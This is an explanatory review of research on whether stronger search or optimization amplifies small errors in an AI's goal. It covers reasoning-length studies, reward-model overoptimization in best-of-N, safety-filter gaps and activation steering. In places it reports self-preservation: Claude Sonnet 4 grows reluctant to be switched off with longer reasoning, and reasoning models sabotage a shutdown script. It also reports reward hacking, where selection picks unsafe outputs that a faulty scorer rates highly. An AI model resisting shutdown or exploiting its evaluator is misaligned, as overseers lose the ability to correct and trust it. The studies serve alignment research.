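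*Goodhart's Curse* also acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out the exact conditions for the effect. An AI that maximizes smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces and no happiness. But making people happy also produces more smiles than there would otherwise be, so counting smiles misleads only once a search gets close to the maximum number of smiles, as in the sudden form of Goodhart's law.

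### The reply that values guide the search

Critics of this argument reply that an agent's values can influence which plans it thinks of, which ones it develops and when it stops looking, without being a score that it tries to maximize. For example, a parent who wants a good weekend with the children thinks of a few outings and picks one. The parent wouldn't want to search every conceivable weekend for the one that feels best to imagine, because that weekend might go badly in practice.

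An agent that understands its own thinking could limit its search deliberately. Suppose the warehouse robot values intact glasses and knows that its forecasts are poor on wet floors. It can predict that an exhaustive search would probably pick a wet route whose forecast is too optimistic, and that glasses would break, so the search is a bad plan by the robot's own values. The agent from the earlier example that overrates one option in 10,000 could reason the same way. If it knew how common the overrated options were but couldn't recognize them, it would do better to stop after roughly a thousand options than to continue to 10,000.

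A robot whose only goal was a high number from its route-scoring network would have no such reason to stop, since an inflated forecast would meet that goal. The critics therefore advise against building agents that aim for a good evaluation, even if the evaluation is supposed to measure something worthwhile. They accept that an agent with ordinary values will sometimes overrate a plan by accident, but they claim it won't look for such plans on purpose, so it should encounter far fewer of them.

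This is a good answer for errors that the robot itself would regard as mistakes, such as a bad forecast, but it doesn't work for errors in the goal. The robot that can't see hairline cracks has no reason to avoid a route that causes them, and knowing itself better would not give it one. Approximate alignment concerns errors in the goal, so this answer does not refute the prediction.

The critics also argue that a goal can be slightly wrong without much harm. A robot that gives speed a little too much weight still delivers glasses, and it doesn't look for ways in which its goal differs from its owner's. That is true, but an agent can move away from the intended goal without trying to, as the walker with the faulty compass did on reaching the wall. The outcome depends on the error. Giving speed slightly too much weight has a limited effect on every plan, but a goal that ignores hidden cracks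 can make a disastrous plan look perfect.

The game-playing programs in the earlier experiments can't settle this dispute because they don't reason about their own search. The policy prior limits the search somewhat, but the program doesn't choose that limit. Networks that learned to plan without a built-in search are a better test.

### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. The network was recurrent, meaning that it carried an internal state from one step to the next, and its designers gave it no search procedure or world model.

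The researchers found a plan in the internal state that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead, and showed that this plan helps cause the moves. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. At the start of a level, the network also sometimes walks in circles, which brings no box closer to a target but gives the network extra computation before it commits to a push. The researchers showed that training rewards this habit, so the network has in effect learned to increase its own search effort.

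*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later worked out part of the mechanism. Some channels of the network's internal state each stand for a direction, and high activity at a location in one of them means that a box there will go in that direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using connections that encode how each move changes a position. If part of a path gets a negative value, the same connections spread that value backwards, which erases the last few steps and lets another path replace them.

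The process seems closer to repairing a draft than to scoring thousands of finished plans and picking the one with the highest score. A planner of this kind may be less exposed to the optimizer's curse, because it does not select a single plan from a large set. But it still has to favour some paths over others, and it could favour the wrong ones.

The Sokoban network made better plans when given extra thinking steps, judged by the intended objective of getting boxes onto targets. But these results don't measure any difference between the network's goal and the intended one. Researchers could test the prediction more directly by adapting the red doors from the 2019 paper. They could train the network only on levels where every target is red, then add other red squares and check whether extra thinking steps make it more likely to push boxes onto those squares.

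### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to use these steps well, and users can often set how much the model writes. The length of this text is only a rough measure of how hard the model searches, because a longer text may compare more options or just repeat itself.

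More reasoning usually helps, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which it might make models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, they tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In one set-up, they asked the models to think more or less, with limits of up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other, they let each model decide how long to think, drew five answers per question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

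The simplest task was to count the fruits in a prompt that contained an apple, an orange, and either irrelevant statements about probabilities or some lines of computer code. The correct answer is always two. The table shows some of the largest effects and the results of a safety test described below.

| Task | Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% correct | 85–90% |
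| Counting, with five irrelevant statements (model chooses length) | DeepSeek R1 | 70% correct | 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% correct | about 80% |
| Accepting being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% of answers | 47% |
| Accepting being switched off | OpenAI o3 | 72% of answers | 76% |

The models' written reasoning suggests why they failed. They tried to use everything in the prompt, and they considered the simple answer but then returned to the distractions. Some also mistook the question for a famous puzzle. When a prompt resembled the birthday paradox but asked how many rooms it mentioned, they started on the mathematics of shared birthdays.

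In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but much less informative. Gema and colleagues found that a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed this. That suggests the models were wrong about what predicts grades, not that they had some other goal, although the shift resembles a search that drifts towards a wrong target.

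None of these tasks shows a model exploiting its own evaluation, because Gema and colleagues measured whether the answers were right, not how highly the model rated them. The results for lengths that the models chose themselves are also harder to interpret, because confusion may make a model write more. On the logic puzzles, longer answers were clearly worse when the models chose how long to think, but when the researchers set the budget, Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse and then recovered.

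The safety test is more closely related to goals. One question is whether the model is okay with being unplugged in favour of a better assistant, and the only possible answers are yes and no. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted less often and wrote more about a reluctance to stop existing, though it often questioned whether the reluctance was real. No other model showed a consistent trend in this direction on the test. Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety-related tasks and chose to analyse this one because its trend was clear. Most of the others had flat or noisy results. With so many combinations of task and model, a few clear trends in either direction would not be surprising.

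### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can fail because it reliably aims at the wrong thing, or because it does something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two kinds of failure by giving models the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose two robots should each put a box at the 10-metre mark. One always puts it at 13 metres, and the other puts it at 7 metres half the time and at 13 metres the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first robot's error is all bias, because it always misses by the same 3 metres, while the second's is all variance, because its results average exactly 10 metres.

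The first robot behaves as if its goal were the 13-metre mark, and better planning would only get it there more efficiently. The second robot's errors do not point to any other goal. Averaging several attempts would correct the second robot's errors but not the first's. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first robot and 100% for the second.

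An agent with a stable but slightly wrong goal can also make inconsistent choices if its search is weak. Garrabrant's example, in which the agent picks the number furthest from .499 instead of the one furthest from .501, shows this well. The best possible choice is 0, but with ten draws the agent ends up near 1 about half the time. Measuring each pick by its distance from 0 gives these figures:

| Numbers drawn | Average squared error | Share from inconsistency |
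|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | practically 0% |

Error here means distance from the best choice, and the value lost stays tiny. As the search gets stronger, the agent settles on the choice that scores best under its wrong goal, and its errors become consistent. If reasoning models behaved like this, their errors should become more consistent the longer they reason.

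### What happened to the two kinds of error

Hägele and colleagues found the opposite. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On questions where the models reasoned longer, a larger share of the error came from inconsistency. On programming tasks, that share rose with the number of actions the model took.

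Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still clearly less consistent, although its accuracy was about the same.

They also increased the reasoning budget directly, which is a closer test of the prediction. Larger budgets improved performance and slightly reduced the inconsistent share for every model except Sonnet 4. So although attempts that happen to run long are less consistent, giving a model a larger budget does not usually make it less consistent. A likely reason is that attempts often run long because the model has gone wrong, while a larger budget gives it time to find and correct mistakes.

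The inconsistent share of error can rise without bias falling. If bias² stays at 1 while variance grows from 1 to 9, the share rises from 50% to 90%, but the model's average answer is as far from the right one as before. A large increase in bias seems unlikely, though, because accuracy was similar in the longer and shorter halves. Bias can also have causes other than a wrong goal. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer on every attempt at a physics question may have learned a wrong fact.

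These results suggest another explanation for Claude Sonnet 4's answers about being switched off. A model that answered yes or no by coin toss would accept being switched off 50% of the time, so a fall from 60% to 47% could reflect less consistent answers rather than a stronger wish to survive. Hägele and colleagues give an example in which the same model answered a question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt.

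In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimizer, a hand-written program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They wanted to know whether a network learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue it reliably. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Over a sequence of steps, the share of error that came from variance rose for networks of every size. This suggests that larger networks had a nearly correct goal before they could carry out a long series of steps reliably. But reaching the bottom of a smooth bowl is a very simple goal, and approximate alignment is most likely for goals that are hard for a network to represent.

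Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two kinds. The first is the model's departure from its training objective, and the second is that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, because the right answers were known. They expect the first kind and the variance to shrink as models improve, which would leave badly specified training objectives as the main source of error. Approximate alignment in the 2019 sense is an error of the first kind, so if they are right, it would matter less in more capable models.

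### Disputes about what inconsistency means

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions whether the result is about the models at all. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers seem plausible, while a long argument can make almost any answer seem plausible. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model wrote them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because this difference between short and long arguments is a property of the question.

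In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though it hardly ever errs. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM therefore doubts that a high inconsistent share should reassure anyone about an AI's goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that we would be in a much better position if a model's bias were that small, and that simple measurements predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. The reply is fair for that example, but the share is still not a reliable measure of danger, because it can also be high when the bias is large and the variance is larger.

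*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related complaint that the measure combines problems with different causes and remedies.

Newer models look more consistent on a stricter test. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. They calculated the entropy of the answers across these positions, which is 0 if all the answers agree, about 0.2 if one of the 20 contradicts the rest and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions.

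Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Fable, averaged 0.06. A model would score about that if one of its 20 answers differed from the rest on three in ten questions. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data behind *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. But the questions in their own tests are much shorter than the science and programming tasks, so the new results do not show that current models stay consistent over long reasoning.

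Their points about ambiguity and indifference also apply to the question about being switched off, which allowed only two answers. Graham and colleagues describe a similar case, where reasoning models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. The models mostly stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over the task.

Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad behaviour were much less consistent, with average entropies 0.10 to 0.85 higher. For example, one trained on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Another had learned to identify as Adolf Hitler, and was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself. The two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so some of their contradictions may come from general damage.

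Testing the prediction on language models requires a model with a stable, slightly wrong goal, but narrow fine-tuning may produce a model with no stable goal. Graham and colleagues found that training on longer written reasoning only partly solved this problem. Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning restored normal consistency in models they had trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, but they ran only a few such trials.

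## Choosing among many model outputs with an imperfect score

It is hard to tell whether a language model has a stable goal of its own, but researchers can supply one from outside. In a procedure called best-of-N, they draw N outputs from the model, score each with a separate network, and keep the highest-scoring one. Developers use best-of-N to get better answers without retraining a model, and it is also the simplest way to test what happens when selection by an imperfect score gets stronger.

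### What changes when N grows

In best-of-N, the model, prompt and scorer stay the same as N increases. Unlike tree search, best-of-N doesn't use early results to decide where to look next, and unlike training, it doesn't change the network. Any change in the true value of the chosen output therefore comes from selection alone.

Suppose someone ranks every output the model could produce for a prompt from the lowest score (0) to the highest (1). A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of N falls below a point u only if all N outputs do, which has probability uᴺ. From this one can calculate how far best-of-N moves from the original model:

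KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.4 for ten outputs, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for 60,000, so each tenfold increase in the number of outputs eventually adds only about 2.3. But the chance that the chosen output comes from the top 1% of scores rises quickly, from 2% with two outputs to 47% with 64.

Best-of-N uses a scorer that is separate from the model, so it shows the effect of selecting outputs for a slightly wrong target. It can't show whether training gives a model a slightly wrong goal, or whether the model would search for outputs that satisfy such a goal.

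### The curves from 2022

Human judgements are too expensive to collect for thousands of settings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer, in place of people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers with a small scorer and measured their true value with the gold one.

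As optimization pressure increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N and when they trained the language model against the small scorer by reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's average score is 0, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

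α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends downwards. With best-of-N, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In terms of N, the decline is slow. If the peak were at 100 outputs, the formula implies that about a quarter of the gain would be gone at 10,000, and all of it only at about 5 million.

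Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, so the fall was predictable, at least for these scorers.

Larger scorers had a higher α and a lower β, so selection with them helped more and the decline was weaker. More training data also helped, although scorers of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. Selection improved a 6-billion-parameter model less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence and their overestimation gaps were nearly equal.

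Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce a gain or a loss, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare them. At equal scores from the small scorer, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mainly to answers unlike those the scorers were trained on, since independent, normally distributed errors would not cause it to fall. Their experiments leave out any difference between the gold scorer and what people want.

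### How much selection the training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and smaller scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and selected among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each smaller scorer, they recorded the gold score at the best N.

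This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest scorer, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The first two are too close to settle the exact shape for that scorer. For the two larger scorers, the square root fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm when the comparisons contained no noise. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the square root of log M by only 41%.

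Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed. In that model, no selection method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true values, K is the limit on the method's KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, stronger selection cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. The paper recommends letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, which for best-of-N means increasing N roughly in proportion to that number. The formula implies that gains level off, but it doesn't explain why true value falls, because that depends on the mistakes a particular scorer makes.

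### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

On mathematics problems, researchers can check answers directly and don't need a gold scorer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and used an openly available reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per question.

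As a remedy, they trained a second network to reproduce the scorer's internal activity on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the score. The aim is to lower an answer's score most where the score is least reliable, as with using the lowest of several value functions in reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

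| Task | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement with N as monotonic, but their figures still show a drop of 1.5 points. They had trained the second network only on GSM8K, yet on the two harder tasks the best approach was to ignore the score and pick the most familiar-looking answer.

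Part of the problem was formatting. In one example, the scorer ranked first, out of 1,000 answers, a long, incorrect solution that didn't present its result in the required form. The penalty moved that solution to 996th place. Preferring long explanations to correct ones is a real error in the target, but a crude one that better scorers may not have.

### Errors among the highest scores

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of scorers in *Whether or Where?* and found that true value fell much less often. They combined 13 learned scorers with five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. They also proved that stronger selection can lower true value only if, somewhere in the ranking, outputs with higher scores are worse on average than outputs with lower scores. They therefore measured how often answers in the top eighth of each ranking were correct.

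In 59 of the 65 combinations, these answers were at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions involved a Python programming test. One of those scorers did best at N = 2, and its choices were 5.9 percentage points less accurate at N = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the losses ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of the three had 340 billion parameters, so selection can lower accuracy even with a large scorer.

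They measured errors at the top on half of the prompts, then used the other half to test whether those errors predicted when a lower N would give better answers. The measure separated the cases where a lower N helped from the rest with a score of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But ordinary rank accuracy, how often a scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, scored 0.972, and the difference could easily be chance.

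The small N makes that result less surprising. When N is 32, an error that affects only one answer in 10,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so the experiment could not detect the rare, large errors for which average accuracy is most misleading. The comparison also depends on few cases, since a lower N clearly helped in only nine of the 130 tests.

In another experiment, Gui and colleagues used up to 256 answers to mathematics questions and four scorers. When the scorers received both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear fall, even on GSM8K, so the fall that Yu and colleagues found is not a general feature of that task. The scorers that Yu and colleagues named for comparison had about a billion parameters or fewer, while the two that Gui and colleagues examined most closely had 4 and 8 billion.

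The one clear failure came when a scorer received answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256. But accuracy did not clearly fall when the scorer received the usual conversation layout with the question hidden, so the unusual input format may have caused the drop.

### Robots with three kinds of faulty scorer

A scorer can also make errors because it predicts the physical world wrongly. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot controlled by a network that takes in camera images and instructions. At each decision, the network proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one.

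The researchers introduced errors only into the simulator that scored the actions. They either added random errors of about 10 centimetres to objects' predicted positions, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows results for 60 task settings, with ten runs each.

| Scorer | N | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
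| Exact simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Errors in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Overall, selection with a faulty scorer did slightly better than no selection, but it lost much of the safety benefit of an exact scorer. The position errors removed nearly all of that benefit.

In some groups of tasks, choosing among more outputs made results worse. On the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so they don't show how common the problem is. With more runs per task, safe completion near people still fell, from 77% to 64%, but a similar fall in an obstacle-avoidance group became weaker.

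They also counted unsafe actions that the simulator had predicted to be safe. With position errors, and when only actions that looked safe could be selected, the count rose from 95 decisions at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Some of this increase may come from 268 decisions that the N = 5 count leaves out because none of the five actions looked safe. The count also rose with N for the two arm errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Fewer runs broke a safety rule with selection than without it, so selecting with a larger N seems to have removed many of the dangers the simulator could predict but led to more of those it missed.

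Choosing among the actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, often worked better than always taking the top one. It raised safe completion to 53.0% and 52.2% for the two arm errors. Both rates are higher than when the robot always took the action that the exact simulator scored highest. This is possible because even the exact simulator scored only the next five control steps, not the whole task. Khattar and colleagues tried several amounts of randomness and found that the best one differed between the two errors.

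### Selection behind an imperfect safety filter

Carlsmith suggests that a motive can tolerate small errors better if it works as a filter. Developers can filter a language model's answers in much the same way, by discarding those that a safety model classifies as unsafe and then using a reward model to pick the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this method on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with up to 256 answers per prompt. They used another classifier to judge whether the chosen answer was safe.

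With one reward model, Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%, although the answers and the filter were the same. At N = 256, the lack of any safe answer that passed the filter accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe share with either reward model. In the remaining cases, 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, an unsafe answer that passed the filter outscored all the safe ones.

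The harm from a filter's mistakes depends on the score used to rank the answers that pass. Wachi and colleagues prove that if extreme scores are sufficiently more common among the unsafe answers that pass than among the safe ones, the chance of picking an unsafe answer approaches 100% as N grows, however rare unsafe answers are. In a simple simulation, 2.5% of the options that passed the filter were unsafe, but best-of-8,192 chose one of them 99.96% of the time.

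The warehouse robot takes the fastest route its filter allows, so a gap in the filter matters much more if it affects the fastest routes than if it affects slow ones.

Less strict selection limits this effect but isn't always safer. Wachi and colleagues tried a method that keeps its choices close to the original mix of answers that passed the filter. With Skywork, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N, because it relied less on a score that happened to favour safe answers.

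### Average value and win rate

Whether best-of-N is a good method also depends on the measure of quality. Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that best-of-N is not the best possible method when quality means average true value, according to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). In theory, a method that penalizes outputs the original model rarely produces can do better.

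Sriraman and Block instead measured quality by win rate, which is how often the chosen output is better than a random output from the original model. They measured the scorer's error by how often it ranks a pair of typical outputs in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is chosen well, and the 2025 method can do much worse than a new variant they propose. Too large an N can still lower the win rate.

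Win rate and average effect agree when answers are either right or wrong, but they can differ sharply when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose selection improves an answer by 1 point in 99 cases out of 100 and makes it 1,000 points worse in the other. Its win rate is 99%, but its average effect is a loss of about 9 points. Win rate is a reasonable measure for comparing chatbots, but it is a poor way to test the prediction about small errors in a goal, because the main worry there is rare, extreme losses.

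### When the model's own probabilities are the score

In machine translation, the score can come from the same model that produces the output. A translation network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole translation. Programs usually look for a probable translation with beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the most probable partial sentences at each step. A wider beam searches harder because it keeps more partial sentences. In an English–German test in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked with a beam of ten and then fell because the translations became too short.

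Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search algorithm that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. They tested it on 2,169 English sentences. A higher BLEU score means that a translation matches a human one more closely.

| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
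| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half the sentences, the network's most probable translation contained no words. The share was 25.8% for a larger and better network. Empty translations were most common for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

An invented example shows how a tiny error can have this effect. If a network gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.5, the whole translation's probability is about one in a million. If the network also gives the empty translation a probability of one in 100,000, exact search will choose it, although random sampling from the network would almost never produce it.

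The harm came mostly from this bias towards short outputs, and disappeared when Stahlberg and Byrne corrected for length. On about half of the test sentences, they restricted exact search to translations as long as the human ones, and it scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 for ordinary beam search. When they instead divided each translation's score by its length, exact search scored 36.4 and beam search 36.3.

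In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blame the rule of picking the single most probable translation more than the network. They found that the network's probability distribution reproduced various statistics of human translations well, while beam search output departed from them. The most probable translations had so little of the total probability that the top one was almost arbitrary. A rule that considers the whole range of likely translations gave competitive results.

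The two explanations are compatible. Giving an empty translation any noticeable probability is a small mistake, and it matters only when a search picks out the single most probable output. This is an example of a small error in a model's own score becoming serious under strong search. But training rewards the network for giving accurate probabilities to human translations, not for preferring the most probable sentence. Engineers chose the most probable sentence as the search target afterwards, so the failure of exact search isn't evidence that the network had learned a slightly wrong goal.

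## Experiments that vary the strength of activation steering

Activation steering changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, whereas best-of-N and exact search only choose among those outputs. While a network runs, researchers add a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and a multiplier sets the strength of the vector. The vector is usually only roughly right and the multiplier is easy to increase, so these experiments seem like another way to test whether small errors grow as steering gets stronger, although a large enough multiplier can also simply break the network.

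### How a steering vector works

Suppose researchers want a language model to write more joyfully. They run it on a set of joyful texts and a set of neutral ones, record the activations at one layer, and average them over each set. The steering vector is the difference:

v = average activations for joyful texts − average activations for neutral texts

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. When the model answers a new prompt, the researchers replace its activations h at that layer with

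h + a × v

where a is the steering strength. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative strength pushes it away from joy.

The vector also includes any other difference between the two sets of texts. If the joyful texts are more religious, the vector will push the model towards religion too. A steering vector is therefore an approximate target, and part of its error comes from the choice of texts.

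Strengths from different studies are hard to compare because the size of the push depends on the length of v and on how large the activations normally are. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, tried strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, measures the push as a fraction of the usual activation size, from 5% to 50%.

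### Steering as optimization of a score

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out how the steering strength a affects a simplified language model. The model turns a context into activations and gives each possible next token a logit, which is a weighted sum of those activations. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the probabilities. They assume perfect training, so these probabilities match the training data exactly.

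Because a logit is a weighted sum, adding a × v to the activations adds a times a fixed amount to each token's logit. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token, this amount is the token's contrast score:

M(z) = average log p(z) in joyful contexts − average log p(z) in neutral contexts

A token with a score of 1 is typically about 2.7 times as likely in a joyful context as in a neutral one. Exponentiating the new logits gives

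steered p(z) = p(z) × exp(a × M(z)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The same formula solves an optimization problem. Suppose someone looks for the distribution q with the highest average contrast score, but pays a penalty of 1/a for each unit of KL divergence from the original distribution p. If pₐ is the steered distribution, substituting the formula above gives

average M under q − (1/a) KL(q‖p) = (1/a)(log Z − KL(q‖pₐ))

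Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals pₐ and positive otherwise, so pₐ is the best choice. In the simplified model, steering therefore has the same effect on the next token as optimizing the contrast score under a KL penalty, and doubling the strength halves the penalty's weight. Developers use the same kind of objective when they train language models on human feedback, but steering applies it to one token at a time, without accounting for the text that follows.

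Suppose the researchers want the next word to be "happy". The candidates are "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and contrast scores of 0, 1 and 1.5.

| Strength a | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Average contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.11 |
| 8 | below 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.43 |

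The average score keeps rising, but the probability of "happy" peaks at about 0.52 when the strength is about 3.5, and then falls. A token gains probability as long as its score is above the current average, and that average rises with the strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it because their scores are lower. As the strength grows without bound, all the probability goes to the token or tokens with the highest score.

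In this case, a smaller error postpones the failure without preventing it. "Ecstatic" overtakes "happy" at a strength of log 9 divided by the gap between their scores, which is about 4.4 for a gap of 0.5. With a gap of 0.05, it would do so only at about 44, and "happy" would still have a probability of 0.86 at a strength of 8. If "ecstatic" scored slightly below "happy" instead, "happy" would keep gaining probability however strong the steering became.

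In the paper's model, every token with a positive score belongs to the target concept, so increasing the strength always makes the concept as a whole more likely. At worst, a model steered toward joy repeats a few extreme words for it. Real vectors can also favor tokens outside the concept. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for optimism included "religious" as well as "cheerful", and those for lying included "spiritual".

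The simplified model also shows why weak steering often does little damage. It starts out matching its training data, so any change makes its predictions worse. When the steering strength a is small, the increase in loss is proportional to the square of a, while the change in a token's probability is proportional to a. Halving a small strength therefore halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter.

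### Where real networks depart from the theory

In a real language model, the steered activations pass through further layers, which don't respond in proportion to the steering strength. The model also rescales its activations before computing the logits. As the strength grows, the steering vector makes up more and more of the rescaled activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the model eventually produces the same next-token probabilities for every prompt, which would make its answers useless.

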